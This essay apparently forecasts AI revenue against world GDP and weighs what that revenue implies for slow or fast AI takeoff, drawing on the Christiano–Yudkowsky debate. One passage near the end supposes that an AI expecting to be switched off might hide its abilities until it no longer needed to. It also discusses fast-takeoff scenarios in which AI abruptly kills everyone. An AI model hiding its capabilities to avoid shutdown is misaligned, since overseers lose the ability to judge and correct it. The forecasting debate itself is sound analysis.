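| Fall for two years, then double every year | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Grow 1.3-fold every year | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Fall for two years, then grow 1.3-fold every year | 11.8 | 15.0 |

A total drop of 36 percent is slightly worse than the fall in chip sales in 2001. But the depth of the fall matters less than how fast sales grow afterwards. If sales fall by only 5 percent a year, or about a tenth in all, as the railways' earnings did, AI still needs 10.2 years to reach half a percent of world GDP. If sales double every year again after the bust, AI gets there in early 2032 even with the 36 percent drop. A bust makes slow growth afterwards more likely, since developers would have less money to train models and build data centres, and customers would be warier of depending on AI.

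People have predicted an AI crash too early before. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of $5,000 against $25,000 on whether a crash would happen by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the bet's revenue thresholds within the first two months of the year, and the side that had bet against a crash asked for its money.

A bust would also have to come soon to make much difference to when AI sales first reach half a percent of world GDP. If sales keep doubling, they will get there in early 2029, so a crash in 2030 would come too late to delay it. AI sales might then fall back below half a percent for years, as chip sales did after 2000.

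## Why might it take AI only a few years?

One more year of growth like 2026's would bring AI sales to nearly half a percent of world GDP. Even if growth slowed to a doubling every year, that would be enough for the faster view to hold. The faster view therefore depends on whether something soon pushes growth well below doubling.

### Forecasting revenue from better models

The simplest forecast extends past revenue growth. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, tried something different in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relate the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many AI benchmarks into one number. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The best models stood at 161 in August, and the index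 was rising by about 15 points a year. Starting from Anthropic's reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, the relationship is:

revenue = $65 billion × 10^((ECI − 161) / 15)

Half a percent of world GDP is about ten times $65 billion, so Anthropic alone would reach it in August 2027, at an ECI of about 176. But the AI Futures Project expected growth to slow soon, and its median estimate of the current growth rate was 5- to 7-fold a year. The group built its method to predict when AI will take over programming at AI companies, and the dates in the table are not its own forecasts. They are calculated from its growth rates, starting with Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October and with world GDP growing by 4.6 percent a year.

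| Yearly growth factor | Anthropic alone passes 0.5% | Anthropic alone passes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the past relationship) | End of September 2027 | January 2028 |
| 7 | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5 | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| 2.4 (the pace from July to October 2026) | April 2029 | February 2030 |

Adding OpenAI at a constant $50 billion brings the half-percent dates forward by only a few weeks.

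Growth has been below the assumed range since August. At 5- to 7-fold a year, Anthropic's run rate would have reached $97 billion to $106 billion by the end of October, well above the actual figure. Quarterly revenue fits the assumed range better. It was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $11.6 billion for the second and about $17 billion for the third. If revenue grew for a year at the rate it did from the second quarter to the third, it would increase 4.6-fold.

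The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its method leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how much computing developers use to serve customers and what margin they earn on it. Revenue might also not keep rising exponentially with the index. Customers compare models with one another, so one developer's sales can slow while the best models keep improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Competition between developers matters less for the whole industry's revenue, because customers who leave one developer usually go to another.

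### Could progress speed up?

In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

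If the index rose by 30 points a year, and each 15 points still multiplied revenue by 5 to 7, Anthropic's revenue would grow 25- to 49-fold a year and pass 0.5 percent of world GDP in May or June 2027. Customers probably couldn't change their budgets that quickly, and Anthropic probably couldn't find enough computers to serve them.

The evidence for the speed-up is also difficult to check. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which are less messy than the work customers pay for. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks, in which the length of task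 that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. Naam's data come mainly from inside AI companies and may not describe a bank or a law firm, but they are closer to what customers buy than test scores are.

### What OpenAI expects

OpenAI's forecasts describe a slower path, but sceptics have repeatedly thought even that too fast. In April 2025 the company was forecasting revenue of $129 billion for 2029. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called this fantasy because revenue had been under $4 billion in 2024 and would have to more than double every year for five years. Revenue has more than doubled in each of the first two years, to about $35 billion in 2026, and now needs to grow only about 1.5-fold a year to meet the forecast.

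OpenAI later forecast more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030, and by September 2026 it had raised that forecast to $350 billion. World GDP will be about $153 trillion in 2030, so the two forecasts equal 0.18 and 0.23 percent of it. If Anthropic's revenue matched OpenAI's by then, the two would have $700 billion, and other sellers would need only $66 billion more to bring AI sales to 0.5 percent of world GDP. If sales then grew 50 percent a year, they would pass 1 percent in 2032.

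Companies raising money have a reason to forecast high, and OpenAI's run rate stopped growing just after it made the latest forecast. Its run rate has to grow about 1.7-fold a year from November's $50 billion for the company to bring in $350 billion in 2030. That is slower than OpenAI grew in 2026, but faster than ByteDance grew on its way to $100 billion. Even so, AI would take about four years to reach half a percent of world GDP on this path, without any speed-up in research.

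### How much spending could AI draw on?

AI sales on this scale need customers with enough money to spend. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, transcribed in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman went through the US economy sector by sector to show how much of it could use AI without breaking existing rules.

| Sector | Size in the US, according to Shulman | What AI could do there |
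|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Run robotic factories, which are already legal |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | Handle sales and some of the management |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | About $1 trillion | Take orders and track stock |
| Software | Close to $0.5 trillion | Write programs, which is almost unregulated |
| Driving, warehouses and construction | Hundreds of billions each | Drive, move goods and make permitted building work more efficient |

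Even in medicine and law, Shulman thought, a licensed professional could carry out the machine's advice and so serve many more people.

The US sectors in the table add up to at least $5 trillion. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so similar sectors worldwide might come to $20 trillion, and $600 billion of AI sales would be 3 percent of that. But using AI in factories, kitchens and warehouses and on roads mostly requires robots or self-driving vehicles, which companies have to build and install. Software and finance alone might come to $6 trillion worldwide, and AI sales would have to equal a tenth of that. To reach half a percent of world GDP in two or three years, the AI industry would therefore have to get most of its revenue from work that people do on computers.

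Yudkowsky replied that the list included only favorable factors and none of the failures common in history. He said societies fail to do many useful things, such as fencing off roads so that nearly reliable robotic cars could use them. Shulman answered that past growth already reflects a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI would still be very large after a normal discount for it.

Shulman and Yudkowsky were arguing mainly about GDP, and Yudkowsky's doubts apply less to the size of the AI industry. He found it easy to imagine "massive AI chip usage" in an economy that otherwise gained little. In that case, AI sales could pass half a percent of world GDP even if most of the benefits Shulman described never arrived.

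### What productivity gain would pay for it?

Burnham's $220 billion estimate for OpenAI depends on how much AI raises the productivity of remote work and how much of the gain sellers capture. He took remote work to be 20 percent of world GDP because Epoch AI had put it at about a third of US work tasks, and the share is probably lower elsewhere. For the AI industry as a whole, the same reasoning gives:

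AI sales as a share of world GDP = 0.2 × productivity gain × share captured

Sales of half a percent require the last two numbers to multiply to 2.5 percent, and sales of 1 percent require 5 percent.

| Productivity gain on remote work | Share sellers must capture for 0.5% (about $600 billion) | For 1% (about $1.2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
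| 100% | 2.5% | 5% |

A reasonable guess is that AI sellers capture a tenth of the gain from AI. Burnham cites an estimate that consumers benefit from AI, beyond what they pay, by about ten times AI revenue, which would mean that sellers keep about an eleventh of the total. AI would then have to raise productivity in remote work by a little over 25 percent for its sales to reach 0.5 percent of world GDP. If programming is a guide, this is possible, since programmers who adopted all the available tools released about 30 percent more software. But most other workers use AI much less, so gains of this size are not close in every occupation.

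Spending this much on AI looks possible for buyers. Half a percent of world GDP is 2.5 percent of the value of remote work, or $1,500 a year for a worker who produces $60,000. Many companies already spend more than that on software for an office worker. But spending would have to average 2.5 percent across all remote work, so a firm that pays $10,000 for each programmer has to make up for several workers who use a free chatbot.

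In its prospectus, Anthropic cites a higher estimate of the gains, from the research firm IDC, and suggests that it is probably too low. According to Mint, IDC puts AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 at $22.5 trillion. If the count starts in 2026, that is 2.6 percent of world GDP over six years. If AI sellers captured a tenth of it, their sales would average 0.26 percent of world GDP. On this forecast, sales would reach half a percent only near the end of the period, or if sellers captured a larger share.

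### Selling over networks that already exist

Unlike railways and power companies, AI developers don't have to build a network to reach their customers, because they sell over the internet to people who already own phones and computers. They can therefore reach customers in many countries sooner after their first sales than a railway could. Cyprus Mail reports that over 30 percent of the companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026.

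The AI industry still has to build data centres, though not a network to its customers. Another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. Data centres have an advantage over railways, because a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, while a railway line depends on the towns along it. Builders therefore run less risk of putting capacity in the wrong place, though they can still build too much.

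### How many data centres would it take?

Engineers measure the size of an AI data centre by the power it can draw. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion to build, including the chips, according to Epoch AI. To recover that over five years with a return of up to 10 percent, the owner has to charge $10 billion to $13 billion a year, and electricity adds somewhat under $1 billion. AI developers would then pay about $12 billion a year for each gigawatt.

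Anthropic earned $1.70 in sales for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, which gives sales of about $20 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI earned less than a dollar in sales for each dollar it paid Microsoft in 2025, so the table also shows lower ratios.

| Sales per dollar of computing | Yearly sales per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $600 billion | Gigawatts for $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
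| $1.70 | $20 billion | 30 | 60 |
| $1.20 | $14 billion | 42 | 83 |
| $1.00 | $12 billion | 50 | 100 |

At the same ratios, sales of $131 billion need 6 to 11 gigawatts. Reaching half a percent of world GDP would take another 24 to 39 gigawatts, costing $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion. The four largest US spenders are investing about $730 billion in 2026 and may exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027. If most of this money goes into data centres for AI, the industry could have enough capacity to reach half a percent around 2028 or 2029. Building enough for 1 percent would take a year or two longer at the same rate of spending.

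Existing contracts point to slower growth than the AI Futures Project assumed. Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. At $20 billion in sales per gigawatt, that supports about $170 billion, a little below Anthropic's revenue target for 2028.

The payment schedule leads to a similar conclusion. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its computing contracts in the year to September 2027. At $1.70 of sales per dollar of computing, that supports $120 billion of sales. If revenue grew 5- to 7-fold a year, sales over the same twelve months would be $175 billion to $210 billion. Anthropic has contracted for enough computing to roughly double its revenue. To grow faster, it would have to find more computing or earn more from each dollar of it.

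Anthropic can still sign more contracts. Beyond its fixed commitments, it has $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint. It has also bought capacity that was already running. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic’s S-1, reconstructed from the record* reports that it pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. That would be $50 billion a year per gigawatt, as much as it costs to build a gigawatt of data centre capacity. Either Anthropic is paying a very high price to avoid waiting, or the fee covers other capacity too.

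OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom cover 26 gigawatts, which Epoch AI expected the company to build within a decade. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google bring the total to about 35 gigawatts, which is within the range needed for the industry to reach 0.5 percent of world GDP. So the two developers have already planned for an industry of roughly that size, but many of their contracts run into the 2030s.

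### Chips, memory and power

Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at $430 billion a year. If its products account for $30 billion of the $50 billion that a gigawatt costs, it is selling enough for about 14 gigawatts a year. At that rate, Nvidia alone could supply the missing 24 to 39 gigawatts in about two to three years, and other chipmakers' sales would shorten that time. But some of the chips will go to companies that use them for advertising or recommendations, and some will replace older chips.

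Memory is a tighter limit, and Gartner doesn't expect the shortage to ease much before late 2027. AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers for the available memory, so the shortage probably raises the cost of data centres more than it limits the number companies can build. Epoch AI's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt predates most of the rise in memory prices. If a gigawatt now costs $70 billion, developers have to earn 40 percent more from each one to keep the same margin.

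Drawing 30 gigawatts all year would use about 260 terawatt-hours, or roughly 6 percent of US electricity consumption. New power plants and grid connections often take years, so some companies arrange their own supply. According to Observer, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic agreed in late September to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report. On-site generators can save time, but a manufacturer must have spare capacity to build them.

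None of these limits rules out sales doubling each year, but together they make 5- to 7-fold growth unlikely to last through 2027 unless developers learn to serve many more customers with the same chips.

### Will investors keep paying?

Anthropic should be able to pay its bills for some time. It has raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. Observer reports that it expected to receive another $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement. Its existing cash alone is almost twice the computing payments due in the year to September 2027.

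OpenAI and the data-centre owners depend more on investors' mood. Cyprus Mail reports that higher borrowing costs and doubts about returns were unsettling the market in the autumn, though Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in new equity and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion lease for chips and servers. One developer's revenue can affect how cheaply the whole supply chain raises money. When OpenAI's run rate turned out to be $20 billion lower than investors thought, the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent and shares in Nvidia, Oracle and Micron also fell, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş*.

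This dependence could slow growth even without a crash. The four largest spenders already invest almost all the cash their businesses generate. They would have to borrow, sell shares or earn much more to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027. Lenders will want to see developers' sales rising.

### Falling prices and cheaper rivals

If the price of AI falls by half in a year, customers have to buy six times as much for revenue to triple. So far, their purchases have grown enough to make up for falling prices. Whether lower prices increase the need for data centres depends on why prices fall. If developers find ways to run a model on half the chips, they can halve the price and still earn the same from each gigawatt. If a rival forces them to halve the price without such savings, they earn half as much from each gigawatt and may stop building data centres.

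Open models, which anyone can download and run, add to the second kind of pressure. Customers can run them on rented computers without paying the developer, so for tasks that open models do well, the price cannot stay far above the cost of computing. This hurts developers more than the industry's sales, which shrink by the developer's margin but still include what customers pay the cloud company to run the model. Sales shrink further if large companies run the models on their own machines, since the spending then appears as investment and electricity.

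One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that competition could hold revenue down, however capable models become, if enough developers stay close to the best. Another thought revenue could be inflated because suppliers finance AI companies that then buy from them. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were due to take part in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement, and Anthropic buys computing from some of them. But this financing mainly raises the suppliers' sales, so it inflates the value-added and investment measures more than what Anthropic's customers pay.

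Competition is the more serious objection. Developers can charge more for the best model as long as customers notice the difference, and Anthropic's growth in the spring suggests that many did. In November, the company put more emphasis on price. Observer notes that it promoted Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for their cost and speed.

### What the safety pauses do to revenue

OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026 for safety reasons. Its revenue still rose by almost half in the third quarter, because customers pay to use models that are already on sale. A short pause can even increase sales if a developer has too few chips to serve its customers and can use the ones freed from training.

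The cost of a pause comes later, when the next model is late. OpenAI's flat run rate in the autumn has other likely causes, so any separate effect of the pauses is hard to see. Safety has also affected the company's finances. TRT Haber reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited safety concerns and the resignations of safety experts as reasons for not selling shares to the public in 2026.

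A lasting slowdown would matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its research. Commercial pressure therefore makes a voluntary slowdown less likely, though governments could impose one.

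The AI Futures Project's method gives a rough estimate of what would happen if developers agreed to improve their models half as fast, so that the index rose by 7.5 points a year. Growth would slow from between 5- and 7-fold a year to between 2.2- and 2.6-fold, and Anthropic alone would pass half a percent of world GDP between January and July 2029, a little over a year later than without the slowdown. If models stopped improving, the method would predict no growth, which is surely too pessimistic, because most firms that use AI still use it for only a few tasks.

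## How large would AI become before economic growth turned explosive?

Economic growth is explosive when world output grows by more than 30 percent in a year. Before that happens, AI would have to reach roughly 28 percent of the world economy if its output doubles every year, or roughly 14 percent if it triples. If AI's abilities jump suddenly, the industry could still be small just before growth turns explosive. How large AI gets while the rest of the economy looks normal is therefore evidence about whether takeoff will be slow or fast.

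### Why steady growth implies a large industry

Suppose AI makes up a share s of world output, and AI's output multiplies by g over the next year while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. World output then grows by:

growth = s × (g − 1) + 0.03 × (1 − s)

The table solves this for s. The dollar amounts use 2026's world GDP of $128 trillion.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI's share just before a year of 30 percent world growth | AI's share just before world output doubles in a year |
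|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% ($36 trillion) | 100% ($128 trillion) |
| 3 | 14% ($18 trillion) | 49% ($63 trillion) |
| 5 | 7% ($9 trillion) | 24% ($31 trillion) |
| 10 | 3% ($4 trillion) | 11% ($14 trillion) |

AI sales could be smaller than these amounts if customers gain much more from AI than they pay for it. If they gain ten times as much, sales need to be only a tenth as large. But sales have to be larger if much of AI's output replaces other output instead of adding to it.

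A small AI industry can cause explosive growth only if its output increases enormously within a year. For the world economy to grow 30 percent in a year, an AI industry that makes up 0.1 percent of world GDP has to multiply its output about 270-fold. The required increase is 55-fold if AI starts at 0.5 percent of world GDP, and 28-fold if it starts at 1 percent.

World GDP gives little early warning of explosive growth. If OpenAI and Anthropic doubled their combined sales of $131 billion, they would add about 0.1 percent to world GDP. The IMF's latest yearly revision of its forecast for 2026 world GDP was about twenty times as large.

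### Christiano's calculation

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging between the two views by asking how much revenue AI would bring in before it could double world output every year. On the slow view, he wrote, the answer is tens of trillions of dollars a year, so full automation of the economy would look like a continuation of the earlier trend. On the fast view, it could be anything from $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

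That range covers six tenfold steps. Christiano supposed that the fast view spreads its probability evenly over them (a log-uniform prior), so that revenue is equally likely to stop within each step. The chance that it gets as far as R before a fast takeoff is then:

P(revenue reaches R, if takeoff is fast) = log₁₀($10 trillion / R) / 6

If takeoff is slow, revenue is certain to reach $1 billion. Under the fast view, the probability is 2/3, because by then revenue has passed through two of the six steps, which rules out a third of the range. Reaching $1 billion therefore favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1 divided by 2/3, or 3/2. The same calculation gives a factor of 3 at $100 billion and about 5 at $600 billion, which is about half a percent of world GDP.

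Someone who began with even odds would put the chance of slow takeoff at 60 percent after seeing AI reach $1 billion, 75 percent after $100 billion and 83 percent after $600 billion. Each of these updates is measured from the bottom of the range, so they cannot be multiplied together. Growth from today's $131 billion to $600 billion would multiply the odds of slow takeoff by only 1.5.

Christiano expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed a run rate of $10 billion in 2025, so the forecast was about right.

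Growing revenue can only count against fast takeoff, which may seem suspicious. Christiano compared this to two people predicting when the world will end. Alice says it will end at time 1, while Bob says it could end at any moment between 0 and 1. Bob's view becomes less likely with each moment that the world doesn't end, but the chance that it suddenly ends and proves him right balances these small losses.

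### How much depends on the range

The result depends on the range assigned to fast takeoff. Christiano was willing to raise the upper end to $100 trillion. One could also set the lower end at $1 billion, on the grounds that nobody seriously expected AI revenue to stop below that.

| Yearly AI revenue | Factor with a range of $10 million to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion |
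|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| $131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| $600 billion | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| $1.2 trillion | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

These changes weaken the result, but none reverses it. Concentrating the probability near the top weakens it more. If fast takeoff always happens when revenue is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, then reaching half a percent of world GDP provides no evidence.

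The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI never makes growth explosive. Chips and cloud computing became large industries without causing explosive growth, and AI revenue of $600 billion would fit that pattern as well as it fits a slow takeoff. So the factor of 5 is evidence for a slow takeoff over a fast one, but it doesn't make explosive growth five times as likely.

### Are today's systems the right ones to count?

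Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the calculation misrepresented his view. He thought takeoff would probably be fast, with the world completely transformed less than two years after people widely understood how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do nearly anything people can. But he didn't regard large language models as early versions of AGI, so his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money those models would make.

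Byrnes compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't specify the half-life of tritium. A physicist would work out the half-life from other knowledge, and no value would be evidence against conservation of energy. Byrnes would likewise forecast language-model revenue from the models' capabilities and the size of their markets, without a log-uniform prior.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does limit what other AI can do before AGI. If other systems transform the world before AGI exists, then takeoff was slow, whatever those systems are called. He concluded that Byrnes must expect them to stop short of perhaps $10 trillion. He allowed that the improbability might lie entirely in growing from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, but asked what principle would make the first amount possible and the second impossible.

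Byrnes suggested that language models might level off after becoming about as important as the internet or the car. He also thought $1 billion was too easy a test, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists had been using poor machine translations since the 1990s. Christiano disagreed that the test had been obviously easy. He wrote that nobody could be sure in advance that training a model to imitate people's behaviour would make it good enough to handle customer support or help programmers.

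Byrnes is right that he doesn't hold the log-uniform prior, and the calculation doesn't determine how much he should change his mind. But Christiano's answer shows that Byrnes needs some prior about where revenue will stop. Revenue has reached $131 billion, which rules out a forecast that it would stop below $100 billion but not a forecast that it would stop at $2 trillion.

Their underlying disagreement is about what language models lack. Byrnes expected AGI to invent new concepts, notice contradictions in its beliefs, and learn permanently from both, repeatedly and without going astray. He thought language models could do only a little of this and would mainly assist skilled people. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work suggests that such assistance can be very valuable, but it doesn't show that the models have the ability Byrnes thought they mostly lacked.

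People also disagree about what proponents of fast takeoff used to predict. In a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one reader recalls rejecting the idea that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed. Proponents now say they never predicted this and merely didn't rule it out. The reader replies that anyone relying on their writings would have made bad predictions.

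### What the two sides expected in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds the best-known version of the fast view. In his debate with Christiano (2021), he said he expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of very fast growth first.

He gave two main reasons. First, governments and institutions prevent many improvements from reaching the economy. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes far longer. Second, some technologies have no dramatic effect until they cross a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies down if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions but keeps growing if each causes 1.001, even though the two reactor designs are almost identical. An AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

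Christiano thought AI companies could get to a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting existing spending on technology research. Later, he expected revenue "probably in the trillions", and even more money from investors hoping for future profit. Google was then about 1 percent of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10 to 20 percent. In 2026 that would be $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion.

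Yudkowsky called this picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he did not rule out a large AI industry. He said AI chatbot companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar business within ten years. He could also imagine AI making trillions by persuading people to give away their money, though he didn't expect it.

He also argued that the system that ended the world might not come from the profitable part of the industry. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of transport spending, and most of that spending did nothing to produce it. Companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI research while a small team built the decisive prototype using a neglected approach. If so, even a very large AI industry is weak evidence against him.

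Events in 2026 match parts of Christiano's picture. He described companies expanding chip production and bidding up the prices of what they needed, and memory prices have since more than doubled. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Capital expenditure is a different category, but even that rose by only 84 percent in the year to the third quarter, and revenue has not yet reached the trillions.

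Christiano's more specific guess was far too low. He suggested that annual revenue from Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in 2021, might start below $10 million and double every year. At that rate, $10 million in 2021 would become $320 million in 2026. Even if only 1 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's $131 billion came from programming, that would be about four times as much. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would surprise him, so his view was less likely to be proved wrong but harder to test.

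Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how steady technical progress can still look sudden. In its example, an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it rises from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Revenue might barely reflect the AI's progress until that last year. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide its abilities, which would keep revenue low until it no longer needed to hide them.

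### A large industry and a fast ending

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman also expected AI at roughly human level to set off an explosion of progress in less than a year. But he thought AI would produce a great deal of economic value before then, because a system with weaker general intelligence than a person can still draw on far more experience.

He expected the economic effects to accelerate because later systems could handle their own deployment and would depend less on people. Until AI could automate all of AI research, he thought, the weaknesses holding it back there would also limit its use elsewhere. Once AI could do the research, companies would bid up the pay of AI and hardware researchers, and much of the effort would go into building better AI.

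Shulman separates how large AI becomes before the last stage from how long that stage lasts, while Christiano's calculation combines them. AI could reach several trillion dollars in sales over a decade and then transform the world in months. In that case, people could have told from AI's revenue that it was important, but not how little time was left before the transformation.

Shulman said he would be convinced that Yudkowsky was right if AI suddenly became much better at programming or university-level mathematics problems because of one discovery instead of more computing. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his own view than on Christiano's. Performance on these problems is a better test of a hidden threshold than revenue, because the improvement can appear before any customer buys anything.

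### Whose forecast looks better in 2026?

In a 2026 online exchange, participants applied these forecasts to AI companies' revenue, which had reached about 0.4 percent of US GDP, or about 0.1 percent of world GDP. One participant considered this surprisingly small for such capable and accessible models, and saw it as a success for Yudkowsky's view. He argued that if people in 2021 had known how good the models would become, they would have expected the economy to show by 2026 whether takeoff was slow or fast.

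Another participant replied that Yudkowsky's view implied much lower revenue, and that Christiano would probably have guessed somewhat too high. Christiano seemed to have expected AI revenue to exceed $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. This participant thought that unlikely but expected more than $1 trillion, which he considered closer to Christiano's forecast on a logarithmic scale.

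Yudkowsky never gave a number, so it is unclear whether $1 trillion is closer to his forecast or to Christiano's $10 trillion. If Yudkowsky expected $100 billion, the size he allowed for chatbot companions, $1 trillion is exactly halfway between the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale. If he expected $10 billion, $1 trillion is closer to Christiano's forecast on that scale. In plain dollars, $1 trillion is far closer to $100 billion than to $10 trillion.

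AI capabilities, unlike revenue, provide evidence for a fast takeoff. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and Yudkowsky won. Under Christiano's original range, the growth of revenue from $1 billion to $131 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of 2.1. If the two pieces of evidence are treated as independent, that would bring the 50 percent back down to 32, nearly cancelling the update from the bet.

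### Why short timelines favour a small industry

The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time AI companies have to grow their revenue beforehand. The table starts from the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

| Years until powerful AI | Revenue by then, growing 1.5-fold a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 billion | $260 billion | $390 billion |
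| 2 | $290 billion | $520 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 3 | $440 billion | $1.0 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 4 | $660 billion | $2.1 trillion | $10.6 trillion |

If AI can replace a company's research staff in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, it may do so before the industry reaches half a percent of world GDP. To reach $10 trillion within two years, revenue would have to grow almost ninefold each year. Revenue can grow faster than that for a short time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026. A year at that pace would take the two developers' combined revenue to about $10 trillion, but growth has slowed a great deal since.

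Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, pointed out this conflict between short timelines and slow takeoff years ago. He argued that if human-level AI were coming in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world growth should already be speeding up. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who built a widely used model of AI timelines, mostly took the lack of a speed-up as a sign that powerful AI was further away, while Kokotajlo mostly took it as a sign that takeoff would be fast.

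The conflict is greatest if AI can improve itself through better software alone, because developers could make rapid progress on the chips they already have, with little need for more customers. If progress also needs many more chips, sales probably have to grow first, because investors will want to see that growth before paying for the data centres.

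## Does a slow takeoff stay within the range of past experience?

A slow takeoff starts within the range of past experience but ends far outside it. World growth could pass its modern record within about two years if AI's output is still doubling or tripling every year when it reaches 1 percent of world GDP. If AI instead takes two decades to reach 1 percent, world growth will probably stay normal for decades more, and AI may never push it past the record.

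### Size, growth and effect on the world economy

An AI industry that makes up 1 percent of world GDP would have a precedent in chips, whose sales should pass that level in 2026. AI's growth rate is much more unusual. The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fivefold in 2026, while chip sales grew about 39 percent a year in their fastest sustained period before the AI boom.

World GDP growth has a much narrower range. It averaged 3.46 percent a year from 1961 to 2024, with a high of 6.6 percent in 1964 and a low of −2.8 percent in 2020, according to Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth*. In 2024, it was 2.9 percent.

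AI's direct contribution to world growth is its share of output times its growth rate. But some new AI output replaces things that people would otherwise have bought, which lowers growth in the rest of the economy. If a fraction d of the new output does this, then:

AI's net contribution = share × growth rate × (1 − d)

An AI industry that makes up 0.5 percent of world GDP and doubles in a year adds at most half a percentage point to world growth, or a quarter of a point if half of its new output replaces other output. That is hard to see in the data, because world growth often changes by more than half a point from one year to the next. At 5 percent of GDP, doubling would add as much as five points, which would be obvious in the data.

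AI suppliers have added little to world economic growth so far. Their value added, counting Nvidia's data-centre chips and the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, rose from roughly $230 billion to $560 billion a year between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. The increase is a little under 0.3 percent of world GDP, and part of it reflects higher memory prices rather than real growth.

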